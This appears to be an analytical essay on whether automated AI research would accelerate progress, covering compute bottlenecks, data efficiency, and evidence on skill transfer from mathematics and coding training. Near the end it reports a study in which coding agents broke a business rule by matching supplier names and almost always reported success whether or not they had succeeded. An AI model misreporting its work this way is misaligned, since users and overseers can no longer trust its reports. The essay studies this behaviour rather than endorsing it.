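| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 5 times | No limit |

The ceilings are lower than in Kwa's model of coding with the same elasticity, because a researcher who no longer has to write code can do other work, but spare labour can't be converted into chips. The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. At an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling would be 512-fold. The three columns are almost the same when labour has only doubled, so early progress is weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

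Anthropic may already be past that early stage. Cotra points out that progress comes from training models with more computing power as well as from better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of past progress and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, she uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in algorithmic progress. In her simple model, which corresponds to the last column of the table, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.

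Cotra then raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This fits with the uplift of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report, although METR's objections to the company's survey apply at least as much to these reports. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

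If labour did produce most of the acceleration without extra experiment compute, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low, because at that value even unlimited labour couldn't speed up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold. Davidson makes the same argument without the numbers. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that a bottleneck could still appear later, which he always found more plausible. He adds that some algorithms may help only larger models, in which case researchers would need ever larger training runs to discover them, however clever their AI was.

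The condition about extra compute may not hold, though. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Greenblatt's formula shows how the share could be that low. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic would have sped up much less without the extra chips, even if AI was the reason for buying them. Its experience would then be weaker evidence of what AI could do with a fixed supply.

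The supply of compute is growing for now. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself would multiply the research input in Greenblatt's formula by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). In the model with an elasticity of 0.7, tripling compute also triples the ceiling, from about fivefold to about fifteenfold. The fivefold limit would matter most if AI took over research within months, before companies could build many more data centres.

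*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent shortage of experiment compute, and METR saw internal data on the subject. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, which covers only one year, while Davidson's later bottleneck could appear over several years.

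## Would automated AI research remove the faults that hold AI back elsewhere?

If a company automates AI research while AI still disappoints most other firms, the company could set its automated researchers to work on AI's remaining faults. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) describes this as the leading companies' plan for jobs full of unfamiliar problems. They would automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how to make AI learn from as little experience as people need.

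Current models are a long way from that. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times what a person takes in.

Making models bigger would barely reduce the gap. In the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, a model's prediction error is roughly

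E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. If a company divides its computing power between the two in the best way, the parameter term is 0.82 times as large as the data term (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. That would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 8.5 (1.82^(1/0.28)), which is close to Patel's own figure of ten. To learn as efficiently as people, AI would need a new method, and somebody or something has to discover it.

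### Can poor learners invent better learning?

Patel had already called the plan implausible in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. People have been trying to build a general learner for most of a century, and he doubts that AI could succeed while it lacks learning abilities that children have. He compares running millions of such researchers to losing money on every sale but making it up in volume. He also argues that the companies don't act as if they believe in the plan, because they train models in a consultant's skills, such as making PowerPoint slides. An automated AI researcher wouldn't need those skills, so a company that expected to have one soon would have little reason to teach them.

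Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the essay that AI only has to speed up the ordinary process of research. Suppose human-like learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and in five years AI does nearly all the coding and helps analyse experiments. He thinks the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might then take only one to three.

Patel's argument assumes that inventing a better way to learn requires already having something like it. Taken literally, this is false, because evolution produced children without learning the way they do. A more plausible version is that poor learners will be bad at open-ended research, which offers few examples to learn from and no quick way to score the work. AI's results on Epoch AI's InnovationEval fit this version. But it is an objection to AI replacing researchers, and Kokotajlo's argument only requires AI to make them faster while people supply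 the judgement it lacks.

Kokotajlo's argument assumes that AI will speed up this discovery as much as it speeds up other research. Cutting 15 years of work to three, or five to one, takes a fivefold speed-up. METR's best guess for Anthropic was twofold, which would cut the work only to between 2.5 and 7.5 years. METR's figure comes mainly from rising test scores, and companies can improve existing kinds of model quickly without getting much closer to a new way of learning.

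The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggested. As he points out in his June essay, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. If it spent $50 million teaching a model to build financial spreadsheets, and customers used the skill a billion times, the training would cost five cents per use. The company could earn its money back before any automated researcher arrived, and spend the profit on chips for research. It might therefore pay for office training whether or not it believed in the plan.

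A successful discovery could also make automated researchers worse at their work for a while. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, calls this a "paradigm tax". Models work well with today's methods partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. Nobody would have written anything about a method that AI had just invented, so AI that matched human researchers on the old methods might fall behind them on the new one. AI could write its own practice material, but this would take time and computing power. Forethought would be surprised if problems of this kind more than doubled the time that rapid AI progress takes. If so, poor learning would slow automated researchers but would not be the barrier that Patel described.

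### Reed's argument for a slow spread

Tom Reed's objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* would apply even to excellent automated researchers. He doesn't expect them to produce AI that is superhuman at everything within a short time, for the following reasons:

1. AI becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. For most work, AI companies have no record of the steps that people took.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
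4. Simulations can't supply what is missing.
5. So outside coding, progress has to wait until companies put AI to work in the real economy and learn from the results.

Reed compares training on descriptions of work to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He suggests testing models on a board game such as Dominion, which has plenty of written advice. A model can learn to write convincing advice about the game and still play badly, because its training rewarded advice that looked good rather than strategies that won.

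Reed has two reasons for distrusting simulations. The first is that researchers can't tell whether a simulation of unfamiliar work is any good. They could write a test of restaurant management and train a model to score very well on it, but by Goodhart's law, the scores might no longer reflect how well it manages restaurants. Only trying the model in a real restaurant would show whether it had improved. Reed's title refers to this outcome, in which an isolated company seems to be approaching superintelligence but is mostly getting better at its own tests.

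The second reason, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product, because many of them don't know until they see it. Reed plays Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that lasts about 12 hours, and says weeks of planning become useless within minutes once the other players start to move.

Reed applies the same reasoning to continual learning. Automated researchers might invent several promising ways for AI to learn on the job, but he doubts they could tell which was best without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

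He presents this as a claim about speed, and he expects superintelligence eventually. He admits that his view of the missing data is partly a guess. He makes an exception for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can learn by being its own customer.

### Does practice in mathematics and code help elsewhere?

Reed's first premise would be wrong if practice in a few checkable fields made models better at everything. The early evidence was mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that the gains carried over to other fields in some models but not in others. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages a model's other skills less than training it to imitate worked answers does, but that the gains outside mathematics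 are limited.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to one model's training helped it with coding but not with everything else. The researchers conclude that success in the training field doesn't reliably predict performance in others.

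Their explanation is that training changes how often a model uses each of its strategies, which can help on some new tasks and hurt on others. In 16 answers to each of 240 questions, one of the models used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that only A and B work on the training problems. In the simplest version of the researchers' theory, training eliminates C and keeps the ratio of A to B the same. The model's success rate then rises from 50% to 62.5% (0.5/0.8) on a new task that needs A, and falls from 20% to zero on one that needs C.

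Agents show a similar pattern. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in one of five settings at a time, including an online shop, a search tool and a simulated household, and then tested them in all five. On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the setting where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller one gained 51 and 3.3 points. Training in one setting sometimes lowered scores in another. After the larger model trained in a simple grid world, for example, its score in the online shop fell from 29 to 10. Training in several settings gave better results overall, which suggests that companies can broaden a model's skills, but largely by training it on a wider range of tasks.

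Working habits may transfer between kinds of work more readily than knowledge of a particular setting. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult repairs to real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and reread less of what it had already read.

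This is the best evidence here against a strict reading of Reed's first premise, because the model improved at work it hadn't practised. However, the researchers trained only one model, once. They also first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so it may have picked up some good habits by copying.

Three of the same researchers later reported a larger effect within coding, in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). After training on 1,700 coding tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Marathon, which involves building complete systems that might take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five projects in 20, up from one. On another benchmark, its typical failed attempt before training passed 86% of the required tests. Training helped it meet every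 requirement, check its assumptions and avoid breaking things that worked.

Businesses would also like AI to have these habits, but Mehta and colleagues didn't test whether the habits carry over to other work. Both studies come from Surge AI, which supplies training data and so benefits if such data appears widely useful.

Training on code might even spread a fault to other kinds of work. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had coding agents built on two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, run parts of a fictional company through its business software. Claude scored above 80% on easy jobs such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, but both models did much worse when a job combined many constraints. One agent, told to buy only from American suppliers, ignored the country listed in each supplier's record and looked for names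 containing words such as "American" or "Northern".

The program ran without an error, so the agent had no sign that it had broken the rule. Agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had achieved it. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that coding practice may have taught the agents to assume they have done a job well if the program runs. They tried only 20 scenarios and didn't test that explanation. But if it is right, more practice on checkable work could make AI more confident in business without making it correct more often.

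The experiments support a weaker version of Reed's first premise. Some skills transfer, most easily between fields that resemble each other or that the model already knows. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, code and science to the large amount of text about all three in models' original training data. There is no such body of text about an insurer's unwritten rules for handling a disputed claim. But most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and AI companies may get better transfer by training on a far wider range of tasks.

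### Would a better learner need much data?

The experiments test trained models, but Forethought's main reply to Reed is about the methods used to train them. A network trained to play chess will be bad at Go, but AlphaZero, the method DeepMind used to master chess, could also master Go. The Transformer was first designed to process text and later worked for images, sound and robot control. People can learn physics even though their ability to learn evolved long before anyone studied it. Forethought expects that a much better learning method invented by automated researchers would also work on ordinary jobs, even if they had developed it entirely on digital tasks.

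Researchers could check this in stages. They might develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learned a computer game, specialist accounting software and a badly designed government website. If it failed on those, they could revise it before trying it on real work. This is a good answer to Reed's doubt about comparing learning methods, since digital tasks already vary widely. It is less convincing for work that depends on customers' reactions, because tests on accounting software can't show what a new customer wants.

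Reed's third premise is that even the best learner can't make progress without data. Forethought replies that companies could collect the data quickly once AI needed only about as much of it as a person does. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 333 years of experience (1,000 × 4/12). Skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI would have to learn from the one person in that role, as an apprentice would.

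Reed doubts that collecting data would go so smoothly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He expects the first months of recordings to disappoint. Researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data before collecting more. These delays could add several years.

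Both sides therefore think AI will need some contact with real workplaces, but they disagree about whether that will take months or years. Transformer describes the wider dispute as mostly about when AI will transform the economy. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to automate most work within a year of an explosion in its research abilities.

### Who would supply the data?

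AI companies may not need special recordings if their customers' work provides the data. Kokotajlo suggests in his comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a large group of AI agents could notice what customers struggle with, build training tasks and update the models. Even if AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, 10,000 copies each gaining experience at a person's pace could collect it in a tenth of the time. Kokotajlo accepts that this wouldn't work for some skills, such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn.

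Patel also expects AI to improve by pooling what its copies learn at work, but with diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a great deal, while the millionth might see almost nothing new. That would help ordinary businesses, because AI could learn the common parts of a job from relatively few customers.

Learning from customers would supply the data Reed worries is missing, but it also supports his conclusion, because the improvement comes from using AI in the real economy. How quickly AI improves this way depends on whether customers let developers train on their data. Many firms believe their data sets them apart from competitors, and Forethought reports that the most successful sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data.

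An AI company could offer to train a separate model that only that customer can use. The customer would keep its advantage, but each model would learn from only one firm's experience, so the benefits of pooling experience across firms would disappear. Even then, managers might not trust the promise, and employees might refuse to help train their replacement. A better learning method wouldn't remove these local obstacles.

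AI research has far fewer of the faults that hold AI back elsewhere, because the company that trains the model also owns the workplace where it is used. If a model designs a bad experiment, its makers can see what it did, ask an expert what was wrong and build a training task from the answer. Reed told Transformer that a shortage of data will slow the automation of AI research too, since much of what researchers know is in their heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Forethought agrees that this could cause a significant delay. But an AI company can start collecting data on its own research right away, whereas to collect data on insurance work it would first have to negotiate with an insurer.

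### What business failures would still predict

Suppose that AI can't do an office job until researchers make a discovery that would take ten years at today's pace, and that firms then need three years to share data and correct the model's mistakes. Automating the job would take 13 years. If AI makes research five times as fast, the discovery takes two years and the total falls to five. Making research ten times as fast would save only one more year. If Forethought is right and firms need only one year for their part, the total at the fivefold speed is three years. In either case, the faster research becomes, the more the remaining wait depends on ordinary firms.

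A failed business project can therefore be weak evidence about whether AI research will be automated but strong evidence about how useful the resulting AI will be to that business, depending on why the project failed. The judgements below apply to the case where an AI company has automated its research but has no new access to its customers' work.

| Why AI disappointed the business | Could automated researchers fix it alone? |
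|---|---|
| It didn't check its work | Partly. Habits of checking seem to transfer between fields, but the AI also needs to know what a good result looks like. |
| It kept repeating mistakes after staff corrected it | Yes, if they discover a much better way to learn. |
| It didn't know how the firm does things | No. A better learner would need fewer examples, but the firm would still have to provide them. |
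| Nobody could tell for months whether its work was good | Mostly not. Simulations might help, but some results depend on how customers react. |
| The firm wouldn't give it access to data | No. The firm has to change its mind. |

Disappointing business results would also be weak evidence that an AI company had failed to automate its research. If a company announced in 2028 that AI now did all its research, and its customers' profits hardly changed over the following year, Reed would say he had expected this.
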